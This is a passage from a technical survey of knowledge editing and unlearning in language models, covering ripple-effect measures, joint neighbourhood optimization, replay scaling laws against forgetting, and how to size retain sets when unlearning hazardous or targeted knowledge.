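On the tests that require a change, IKE did much worse than in-context editing had in 2023, even for an alias of the same person, but its relation specificity of 86% was the highest in the table. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) provides a third comparison, using 100 edits under matched conditions, and putting the fact in the prompt again did better. On Qwen2.5-7B, retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 43.8%, compared with 16.8% for AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method that protects chosen directions. ROME scored 14.5%, slightly below the unedited model's 15.2%.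 How well in-context methods work evidently depends a good deal on how the prompt presents the fact.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because many tests count only successful edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that each method's average then covers a different set of facts. That study also compared two editing conditions using only the facts edited successfully under both, which left just nine facts with logical-generalization tests for one model and eight for the other.

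Some editors store new facts outside the weights and decide for each question whether a stored edit applies. Singh points out another gap in the tests of these editors. He tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three datasets and found none where ignoring the stored edit was the only correct action, so a rule that always applied the edit did as well as a perfect decision-maker. When he withheld the relevant edit for half of a sample, a perfect decision-maker scored 4.2 points higher than the fixed rule. Benchmarks need questions that the edit should not affect, because without them an editor can score well by applying every edit to everything.

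### Gradient similarity as a predictor

Overlap between representations explains much of the damage from unlearning, and the same overlap might carry an edit to the facts that ought to change. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this with a measure they call GradSim. For an edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, with questions $q$ and original answers $a$, it is

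$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big).$$

Each gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of that answer. The score plays the same role as the cosine in the linear model. If it is near 1, a small step along one gradient raises both probabilities, and if it is near 0, the step hardly affects the other answer.

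Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, then compared GradSim with performance on questions whose answers should have changed. The Pearson correlation reached 0.85. But the results formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. They found no significant correlation on the preservation and relation-specificity tests, so GradSim did not predict damage in these experiments.

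Three kinds of failure show how far gradient overlap can depart from logic. Suppose an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria:

- *Negation.* The edited models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation are very similar, so the edit raises the same answer for both.
- *Over-rippling.* Asked which language he speaks, a model tends to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". GradSim is much higher for the wrong answer than for the right one.
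- *Transfer between languages.* In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, an edit in one language often fails to change the answer in the other. The gradients for the two versions are nearly unrelated.

The paper's abstract links all three failures to very low GradSim, but its negation result contradicts this. GradSim was very high in that case, which is why the model gave the wrong answer.

### Entanglement in the model's representations

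Computing a full gradient for every fact is also expensive. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a cheaper measure, CLaRE, that needs only part of one forward pass. It takes the activation $h$ at the last token of the subject's name, in the last of the middle layers that earlier experiments link to factual recall. The score for two facts is the cosine between their activations:

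$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j)=\cos(h_i,h_j).$$

For Llama-3-8B, one such vector takes about 16 kilobytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient.

Baser and colleagues use "ripple effect" to mean unintended changes. They tested whether CLaRE predicts the size of these changes, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact on each of three models. CLaRE's rank correlation with the observed change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 across five editing methods and two measures of change, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

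These figures may overstate how well CLaRE would work in ordinary use. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample. The paper also reports two sets of figures for what it describes as the same Llama 3 pairs and measure of change. The figures are 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison but 0.62 to 0.71 in an analysis of individual layers. Even the lower figures exceed GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47 on that measure.

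CLaRE requires little enough computation that Baser and colleagues could compare every pair in a collection of 11,427 facts. They linked any two facts that scored above 0.7. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was linked to 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Tests restricted to the edited subject would miss most of these links. A developer could use such clusters to choose which facts to protect during an edit or check afterwards.

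A developer can't use the score to judge whether a change is desirable, because neither measure of change records its direction. A fact with a high score could be one that must change with the edit or one that must stay the same. Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and did not build CLaRE into an editing method.

### Editing a fact together with its neighbours

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures wanted and unwanted changes separately. The positive ripple rate is the share of implied facts for which the edited model gives the required new answer. The negative ripple rate is the share of facts marked for preservation that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, the positive rate averaged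 62.5% and the negative rate averaged 64.7%. AlphaEdit had a higher positive rate than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%), but also a higher negative rate (71.2% against 65.9%).

Their method, joint neighbourhood optimization (JNO), starts by listing the facts that should change with the edit and the nearby facts that should not. It then plans all the required changes together, because the same weight matrix has to produce all of them. Let $k_i$ be the vector that enters the edited layer for fact $i$, and $v_i$ the output it should have after the edit. If the edited matrix is $M$, then

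$$\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert=\lVert M(k_i-k_j)\rVert\le\lVert M\rVert\,\lVert k_i-k_j\rVert.$$

Two inputs that are 0.1 apart can have outputs 2 apart only if the matrix stretches some direction at least twentyfold. Huang and colleagues therefore choose the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_i-\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2.$$

The first term rewards the correct new answers $o_i^*$. The second limits how far each output moves from its original value, $Wk_i$. This limit is tighter when $d_i$ is high, which means the fact's input points in nearly the same direction as the input of a fact to be preserved. The last term penalizes very different outputs for similar inputs, with a weight $s_{ij}$ that grows as the inputs get closer.

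Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the planned outputs would produce the right answers. If the main edit or too many related facts fail this check, it rejects the edit. Otherwise it applies the plan with an update like AlphaEdit's.

Huang and colleagues tested it on 839 edits to popular facts, applied in successive batches of ten. The table gives percentage scores for Llama-3-8B. All the methods received the same lists of related facts, and the competing method in each column is the one that did best on that measure.

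| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival | 99.2 | 63.1 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |
| JNO without refusals | 98.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 |

JNO refused 3.7% of the edits, and its scores include those refusals. When they are excluded, it still led on two of the three measures of related knowledge. The terms in the objective largely served separate purposes. Removing the penalty on movement cut relation specificity by 16.3 points, and removing the last term cut logical generalization by 10.9 points.

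The gains depend on how accurate the lists of facts are. In an audit of 200 RippleEdits requests, 95.1% of the facts marked for change and 96.8% of those marked for preservation were correct. Across three datasets, about one neighbourhood in ten contained an invalid or conflicting fact. An editor that follows a faulty list exactly will make wrong changes, and for many facts it is unclear what a correct list would be.

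### The missing specification

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that evidence for one fact rarely settles which other beliefs should change. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and nothing in the report settles which. Even when the direction of a change is clear, its size may not be. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should affect one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

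Philosophers have studied this problem for decades under the name of belief revision. Which related facts should change depends on background beliefs, and an edit request usually supplies none. For example, a request to change the Space Needle's location to London could mean that someone moved the tower, built a copy, or was wrong about it being in Seattle, and each explanation has different consequences for related facts.

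For a case with known right answers, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model on sentences about an artificial world. In that world a person's education makes some occupations more likely without guaranteeing any. A Bayesian model calculated how far each belief should move:

$$P(\text{occupation})=\sum_{\text{school}}P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{school})\,P(\text{school}).$$

Suppose 60% of one school's graduates become architects, compared with 5% of another's. If an edit raises the probability that someone graduated from the first school rather than the second from 5% to 95%, the probability that they are an architect should rise from about 8% to 57%.

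After editing, the language model gave the new school correctly every time. But where the edit should have changed the most likely answer about a dependent fact, such as the person's occupation, the model was right only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed, so a test that looked only for damage to other subjects would have passed these edits. The model had just 83 million weights and did not appear to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so a larger one might do better.

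Benchmarks can also treat a tendency as a strict rule. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) use software to extract rules from a database. One rule gives a person the same nationality as their spouse. Spouses often share a nationality, but one spouse's citizenship doesn't determine the other's. Yet if an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, their test would penalise a model that left her husband's nationality unchanged.

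RippleEdits has a similar problem with Prince's mother. Cohen and colleagues use her identity as an example of a fact that should stay the same when an edit makes Carminowe his sibling. But they also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, which would replace Prince's mother with Carminowe's. The two men could also be half-brothers with different mothers. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions for grammar and whether the object was of the right type, which would not have caught this conflict.

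### Limiting tests to strict consequences

A benchmark need not settle every question about belief, because it can test only the consequences that follow from an edit with certainty. It can leave out less certain ones, such as those about occupations, spouses' nationalities and venom. Hase and colleagues distinguish their probabilistic cases from consequences that have probability 1. *DeltaLogic* (2026) tests only the certain kind. It changes one premise in a logic problem, where the effect is fully determined, and checks whether a model revises the right conclusions and keeps the rest.

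This works well when the problem states all the premises. With a fact about the world, even strict deduction needs other facts to stay fixed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call those facts the deduction anchor. If $E$ is the edit, $A$ the anchor and $\mathcal B$ the set of everything that follows logically from given statements, the editing boundary is

$$\mathcal B(A\cup E).$$

In the birthplace example, the edit sets the person's birthplace to Tokyo. If the anchor contains "Tokyo is in Japan", it follows that the person was born in Japan. If the anchor instead contains "the person was born in France", it follows that Tokyo is in France. Logic alone does not favour either conclusion.

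An empty anchor avoids the choice of which old facts to keep, but then little follows from the edit except paraphrases of it. Keeping every old fact that does not directly contradict the edit also fails, because old facts can contradict it in combination. Each of the two anchor facts is compatible with a birth in Tokyo, but the three statements together are contradictory, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Liu and colleagues propose describing the event behind an edit, which helps to show what stayed the same. In their tests, event descriptions made LLaMA-2-7B-Chat more certain of its answers to related questions than bare facts did. Liu and colleagues also include questions that the event leaves open, for which the correct answer is "I don't know".

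A developer also has to decide how far to follow the deductions. *ThinkEval* (2025) defines an edit as deep to $n$ steps if nobody can deduce the old fact from the model's remaining knowledge in $n$ or fewer steps, and lets the user choose $n$. Once the developer has stated the anchor and the number of steps, a tester can mark the required changes right or wrong. The nationality of Hobson's husband then belongs on neither list, and changing it counts as damage only if the developer specified beforehand that it should stay the same.

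## How much old data prevents forgetting in fine-tuning

Developers can list only some of the facts that an edit should leave alone, so they usually protect the rest by mixing old data into the new training, a practice called replay. Replay comes from continual learning, the study of how networks learn one task after another. Networks trained this way tend to lose earlier abilities as they gain new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence.

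Most measurements of replay come from ordinary fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller body of text. This is an easier case than editing because the developer wants to add something without needing to remove or contradict anything.

### A scaling law for replay

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran about 1,500 fine-tuning experiments. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on web text, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and computer code. The new text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and old data made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training mixture. They judged each run at the point where the model best predicted unseen text from the new domain. They measured forgetting as the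 rise in pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on held-out web text.

This formula fits their results:

$$L_{\text{pt}}=L_{\text{pt}}^{0}+A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}}+E.$$

$L_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, and $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the loss afterwards. $N$ is the number of weights in the model, $D_{\text{ft}}$ is the number of different tokens of new text available, and $p$ is the replayed share of the mixture, from 0 to 1. The positive constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary by domain.

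Forgetting therefore grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with the size of the model. In the formula, a model fine-tuned with a share $p$ of old data forgets as much as a model $1+Bp$ times its size would without replay. For fine-tuning on scientific papers from arXiv, $B$ is 544, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times its size.

Replay does not reduce $E$, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. A rise of 0.06 in the loss raises perplexity by about 6%. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Pretraining ended with very small steps, and going back to larger ones undoes some of the benefit, even if the developer trains only on old data.

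Their rule of thumb is that 1% of old data is enough to prevent most forgetting, and it hardly affects how well the model learns the new text. In one run, 1% was about 600,000 tokens. But the old data needs to be varied. When the researchers restricted the pool of old text and fine-tuned the smallest model on a lot of new text, the model saw the same passages many times, overfitted to them and forgot more of everything else.

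### What 1% achieves in different domains

Replay divides the middle term of the formula by $(1+Bp)^{\alpha}$. For arXiv at $p=0.01$, the divisor is $(1+5.44)^{0.74}\approx 4$. The table compares three domains. Its last two columns apply the formula to the smallest model and 30 million tokens of new text. DM Mathematics is a collection of school-style problems.

| New text | $B$ | $\alpha$ | Reduction in the middle term with 1% replay | Total rise in loss, no replay | Total rise in loss, 1% replay |
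|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 544 | 0.74 | 4-fold | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| DM Mathematics | 9,135 | 0.74 | 28-fold | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 2-fold | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Wikipedia resembles the web text that the models had already seen, so fine-tuning on it causes little forgetting for replay to prevent. The mathematics problems look very different from that text, and replay prevents a great deal of forgetting there. With 1% replay, fine-tuning on arXiv still causes about twice as much forgetting as fine-tuning on either of the other two datasets. Reducing the formula's middle term tenfold would take about 0.2% replay for the mathematics problems and 4% for arXiv. The formula gives 26% for Wikipedia, but that is far outside the range that Bethune and colleagues tested.

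The formula's average error is about 0.5% of the pretraining loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning. On a loss of 3, that is an error of 0.015. For the largest model and 30 million tokens of arXiv text, the middle term is 0.049 without replay and 0.012 with 1% replay. So the formula is useful for predicting when forgetting will be large, but it can't reliably distinguish a small amount from none.

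### Larger shares in continual pretraining

Earlier work on continual pretraining, in which developers resume pretraining on a large new dataset, used much more replay. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) took a model with 405 million weights, already trained on 300 billion tokens of mainly English text, and trained it on 200 billion tokens of German. They kept total training constant, so every old token replaced a new one.

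| Share of old data | Loss on old text | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| Before German training | 2.17 | n/a |
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |

Here 1% prevented only about half of the forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 25% for German and 5% for a newer collection of English text, where 1% had already cut the rise in loss from 0.27 to 0.09. They also cite two other groups that used 30% and 60%. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the average retained loss was still falling between 25% and 50% replay for models of up to six billion weights.

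These results are compatible with the 1% rule. The German dataset was more than 6,000 times larger than the largest that Bethune and colleagues used, and under the scaling law, forgetting increases with the amount of new text. Ibrahim and colleagues also raised the learning rate back to its pretraining peak, while Bethune and colleagues used a thirtieth of the peak.

A developer can adjust the share of old data during fine-tuning instead of fixing it in advance. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adds more old data as forgetting appears. The method matched or beat fixed shares across several domains and model sizes. Replaying old data can also help the model learn the new material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that adding the right amount of general text made a small set of new data as effective as a set up to 1.87 times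 its size. The best share depended on the domain.

### Replay when the original data is unavailable

Most developers who fine-tune an open model don't have its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, let the original model generate the replay text itself. They minimise

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old behaviour counts. For $L_{\text{replay}}$ they compare ordinary next-token training with a penalty on the KL divergence between the original model's predictions, $p_0$, and the current model's, $p_\theta$.

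The two losses pull on the model in different ways. Let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for the token that actually comes next in the text and 0 for every other token. The gradients with respect to the model's raw scores for the next token are

$$\text{next-token: } p_\theta-e_y,\qquad \text{KL: } p_\theta-p_0.$$

At the start of fine-tuning, $p_\theta=p_0$, so the KL penalty has zero gradient and only resists later drift. Next-token training raises the probability of whichever token the text contains. If the original model generated the text, the next-token gradients average out to the KL gradient, though with more noise. With text from elsewhere, they don't, and the model starts to imitate the substitute text.

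Marek and colleagues first tested this on a model with 205 million weights, which they pretrained on web text and then fine-tuned on mathematics. Under the KL penalty, self-generated text worked about as well as real pretraining data, and next-token training was only slightly worse.

They then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They generated replay text by giving the original model only the marker that opens a document. It produced passages such as a version of Cinderella and the beginning of a Python program. The KL penalty nearly eliminated forgetting with either this text or substitute data from OLMo 3, another open model. Next-token training on the substitute data made the model forget more than it did with no replay.

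That last result may not generalize. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that next-token training on a substitute web corpus reduced forgetting in Qwen chat models, and they recommend combining it with a KL penalty. A developer with only substitute text still has good reason to prefer the KL penalty on it, since that penalty doesn't require the model to imitate the text.

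### Replay text has to resemble the behaviour it protects

Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in the chat model with multiple-choice exams, which can miss serious damage. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three chat models on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.4 points on average, but scores on four tests that require written answers fell by 35 points. The training answers were short, and the models learned to be brief. Their median response on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital.

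Shi and colleagues then applied the same KL penalty to different kinds of text:

| Text under the KL penalty | Average decline on five general tests, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1 |
| The new factual answers | 20.6 |
| Text generated from a bare opening marker | 9.2 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | 2.4 |

The third row uses Marek and colleagues' way of generating text but not the rest of their method, so it doesn't fully test that method. The differences are still large. A KL penalty directly constrains the model only on the text where the developer applies it, and documents don't exercise the habits of a chat assistant. Jupiter-N's developers combined both sources when they built the model on Nemotron 3 Super, mixing some of the base model's original post-training data with examples that the unmodified model had generated (*Jupiter-N Technical Report*, 2026).

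None of this shows that 1% is enough for a chat model. Shi and colleagues used one replayed example for every new one. Marek and colleagues used one for every four new examples by default, and in several experiments they gave the loss on replayed examples ten times the weight of the loss on new ones.

### Models with no spare capacity

Replay can't protect old knowledge if the model has no room left. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits of information per weight, or at most about three megabytes for a model with six million weights. They trained one model of this size on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with KL penalties of different strengths. The model trained on less data learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the other got worse at English with every gain in Spanish. In a wider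 set of runs, heavily trained models reached the target loss in Spanish under weak penalties, but with severe forgetting. Under strong penalties, the smallest or most heavily trained models never reached it.

The 1% rule may not hold for models near full capacity, because Bethune and colleagues trained all their models on 100 tokens per weight, which probably left them with spare capacity. Companies train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. It is unclear whether those models are close enough to full capacity for this to matter. Apart from the Verilog test and the one with 205 million weights, most of Marek and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 46 million weights.

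Training fewer weights with LoRA does not reliably prevent forgetting. In the mathematics test, LoRA produced less learning and more forgetting than full fine-tuning. But Marek and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every method, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. Shi and colleagues gave LoRA ten times the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning. Scores on general tests then fell by 13.7 points with LoRA, compared with 28.1 with full fine-tuning, but the LoRA models gained only a third as much new knowledge. Riemer and colleagues also saw severe forgetting with LoRA, although the number of parameters they trained was less than 0.5% of the model's total.

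### Why 1% may not be enough for a targeted edit

The scaling law predicts average loss over web text, but a developer making an edit also needs to know how it affects specific topics close to its target. Suppose one token in 10,000 of that text concerns introductory virology. If an edit raised the loss on those tokens by 2, which would be severe, the average would rise by only 0.0002. The developer could not detect this damage using the scaling law, and mixing 1% random web text into the fine-tuning data would add very little virology to prevent it.

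Replaying old data can protect individual facts unevenly. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, taught models with seven and eight billion weights 2,000 unfamiliar facts until they recalled every one, then trained them on other data. In the hardest case, where the first facts were random pairs of strings and the later training also consisted of facts, recall of the first set fell to 13.5%. Replaying 10% of the original pairs raised it only to 41.6%.

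If replay had protected only the replayed pairs, recall would have been about 22%, so some of the benefit spread to the others. It spread much further when the later training consisted of code, mathematics or chat. In that case, replaying 10% of the facts raised recall from 40.1% to 83.9%, whereas protecting only the replayed facts would have raised it to about 46%. The old facts must still have been in the weights, and replaying a few of them made the rest accessible again.

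Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can lose access to facts without losing the facts themselves. They trained a model on one set of invented biographies and then another. When the new answers came from a narrow range, training first shifted all the model's internal representations in a common direction, which hid old facts with other kinds of answers. Once the model had learned the new facts, further training partly reversed the shift, and the old answers began to return even though no old data was replayed. But smaller changes specific to each fact kept building up and caused lasting loss. A developer who tests a model only once may therefore overestimate the permanent damage, and the amount of replay needed depends on which kind of forgetting has occurred.

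The form of the new data also affects how much a model forgets. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model twenty invented facts one at a time without replay. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if it had been trained on the same statement of each fact repeatedly, and 46% if it had been trained on varied examples.

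Edits also often contradict what the model already knows, unlike most of the new text in the scaling-law experiments. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) taught GPT-2 models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more that conflicted with none of them. Without replay, the smallest model still recalled about 93% of the old facts. When the researchers instead replaced facts the model had learned, accuracy on unrelated old facts dropped below 60%, even with only 10 to 100 replacements. Longer training may explain part of the difference, because the contradictory facts took twice as many passes to learn in full fine-tuning. With LoRA, though, the researchers used the same training settings for both kinds of fact, and the contradictory ones still did far more damage. These are old models, and the experiments don't show how much replay would have prevented the loss.

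Unlearning by gradient ascent opposes the old training even more directly. Its updates do not shrink as the model forgets, so replay of old data has to counteract them throughout the edit.

Self-generated replay is harder to use when the aim is to remove knowledge. The original model still has that knowledge, so its replay text may contain some of it, and a KL penalty on that text would pull the edited model back towards what the developer wants it to forget. The developer has to filter the replay text, but a filter that removes everything close to the target also removes the examples that would best protect related knowledge the model should keep.

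## Choosing and sizing the retain set for unlearning

A developer who filters old data before unlearning has to decide how close to the target the retained examples may come, and how many of them the edit needs. Most unlearning methods use those examples in an objective of the form

$$\min_\theta\; L_f(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell_r(x_i;\theta),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model forgets. The retain loss $\ell_r$ measures either how badly the model predicts the retained example $x_i$ or how far its outputs or activations have drifted from the original model's. The retain weight $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting to trade for a one-unit drop in the retain loss. It equals the ratio $\lambda_r/\lambda_f$ from the general objective, since scaling both weights by the same number only changes the size of the training steps. The weights $w_i$ set how much each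 example counts toward the retain loss, and developers usually set them by showing the model some examples more often than others.

### Count, presentations and coverage

Papers often describe a retain set only by its size, without separating the number of distinct examples, how often training presents them, and which neighbours of the target they cover. A set of 25 examples can give as many presentations as a set of 500 if each example appears twenty times as often. Readers can't tell from either number whether the set covers a neighbouring subject such as virology.

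A linear model shows why the difference matters. Suppose the forget loss pushes the weights with constant force $g$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, and the retain loss is the average squared change in the retained outputs. If the weights move a distance $\delta$ along $v$, the objective is

$$-g\delta+\lambda a\delta^2,\qquad a=\sum_i w_i\langle x_i,v\rangle^2,$$

and the movement stops at $\delta=g/(2\lambda a)$. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the movement. Cutting the set from 500 examples to 25 hardly matters if the 25 are a fair sample, because $a$ is an average. But if no retained example overlaps with $v$, then $a=0$, and no value of $\lambda$ stops the edit from damaging every unseen neighbour that depends on that direction.

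The retain set can also have too few examples that overlap with $v$. If 1% of the retained examples overlap fully with $v$ and the rest don't overlap at all, $a$ is 0.01. Raising that share to 20% makes the movement twenty times smaller with the same $\lambda$. Real edits usually stop before the two losses balance, so it also matters how many times the model is trained on the examples.

In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied the retain weight while removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Their method moves the activations of hazardous text towards those of ordinary text. Their retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tested the edited models on standard MMLU, then again with a WMDP question before each MMLU question, scoring only the MMLU answer. The second test measures whether nearby hazardous text disrupts the answer to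 a harmless question, but not whether the model retains knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as virology.

| Retain weight $\lambda$ | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| 0 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| 80 | 27.3 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| 260 | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |

With no retain loss, the model does no better than guessing. A retain-loss weight ($\lambda$) of 80 restores almost all of the ordinary MMLU score but leaves the second test close to the 25% expected from guessing. Raising the weight from 80 to 260 adds 1.3 points on MMLU and 13.7 on the second test. A developer who chose $\lambda$ using MMLU alone would probably set it too low.

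### How few examples are enough for general ability

Ling and colleagues also cut the retain set from 500 WikiText examples to 25 while keeping the number of presentations fixed. The last column shows MMLU accuracy when a short cue related to biological hazards comes before the question.

| Distinct examples | MMLU | After a hazardous question | After a hazardous cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 41.8 | 56.3 |
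| 250 | 52.9 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 51.8 | 48.4 |

MMLU shows no steady decline, and its lowest value comes at 250 examples. The results have no error bars, so a difference of three or four points could be due to chance. The scores in the last column are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests the test had only 64 questions. If so, the fall from 56.3 to 48.4 is a difference of five questions.

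The improvement in the middle column may not be real either. The comparison doesn't include how much each model forgot, and a model that forgets less also does better on this test. When Ling and colleagues switched off the forget loss, the score was 55.8.

It is still surprising that 25 examples could hold MMLU at 56. One likely reason is that the retain loss compares the edited model's activations with the original model's at every token, so each passage supplies many constraints, and repeating it doesn't teach the model to recite it. Ordinary next-token training overfits more easily, as Bethune and colleagues' experiments showed.

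Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, did find a point at which the retain set became too small. Their method inserts an extra matrix after selected layers and restricts changes to it to directions that the retained text hardly uses. Let $H_R$ hold the activations of all retained tokens, one per column. The method keeps only the directions in which $H_RH_R^\top$ has an eigenvalue below a threshold $\gamma$. For any change $\Delta U$ restricted to those directions,

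$$\lVert \Delta U H_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert\Delta U\rVert.$$

The protection therefore depends on how well the retained text represents everything the developer wants to keep.

Researchers tested the effect of retain set size by removing knowledge of two of TOFU's invented authors from the small model Phi-1.5. The retain set combined questions about other invented authors with WikiText, and they reduced only the number of WikiText samples. Retained performance stayed largely stable under moderate cuts and declined when few samples were left, while forgetting of the two authors hardly changed.

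Lost coverage may be only part of the explanation. $H_RH_R^\top$ is a sum over tokens, so removing text can only lower its eigenvalues. If the threshold $\gamma$ stays the same, more eigenvalues fall below it, which lets the edit move in more directions. In a separate test with the full retain set, raising $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered general utility from 0.520 to 0.504. A developer who shrinks the retain set for a method like this should lower the threshold in proportion.

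Broader coverage can also prevent unlearning here, because the method has no permitted way to change the target if the retained text uses every direction that the forget set uses.

Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, worked with even less text. They gave the original model a prompt telling it to act as though it had never known Harry Potter, then trained a copy to produce the same scores for the likeliest next tokens without the prompt. The training data consisted of 100 questions about the novels and 100 unrelated general questions. On Llama-3.2-3B, the edit had these effects:

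| Training data | Recall of the novels | General questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Forget questions only | 4.5 | 69.3 | 55.2 |
| With 100 general questions | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| With the same 100 under a KL penalty | 6.2 | 69.5 | 57.5 |

The first two scores measure word overlap with the right answers. A hundred questions were enough to restore the MMLU score completely, but not performance on other general questions. The form of the retain loss mattered as much as the data. The KL penalty on the same 100 questions recovered much less, perhaps because it also makes the model match the original probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens.

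How much an edit depends on retained data also varies with the forget loss. When Zhong and colleagues used RMU to unlearn hazardous biology in Zephyr, the model's MMLU score was 57.2 with retained data and 25.5 without it. Their method lost only about six points without retained data, because the prompted model it imitates still writes normal English.

The 100 general questions totaled 914 tokens but made up 41% of all the text in training, far more than the 1% that prevented most forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. In this case the retain set could be tiny, but training had to repeat it many times.

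None of these experiments varied the number of close neighbours. Ling and colleagues cut general Wikipedia text, Wang and colleagues cut only the WikiText part of their set, and Zhong and colleagues chose questions unrelated to the target. The results are therefore little help in estimating how many examples it takes to protect introductory virology.

### Which neighbours to include

Developers usually choose neighbours by topic. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested whether that is the right choice. They removed knowledge of ten famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the effect on three groups of questions:

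- 182 questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from a target's page, such as Emma Watson for J. K. Rowling;
- 150 questions about people in the same profession;
- 212 questions about other people with the same sentence structure as the forget set. If the forget set asks when Rowling was born, this group asks when Nelson Mandela was born.

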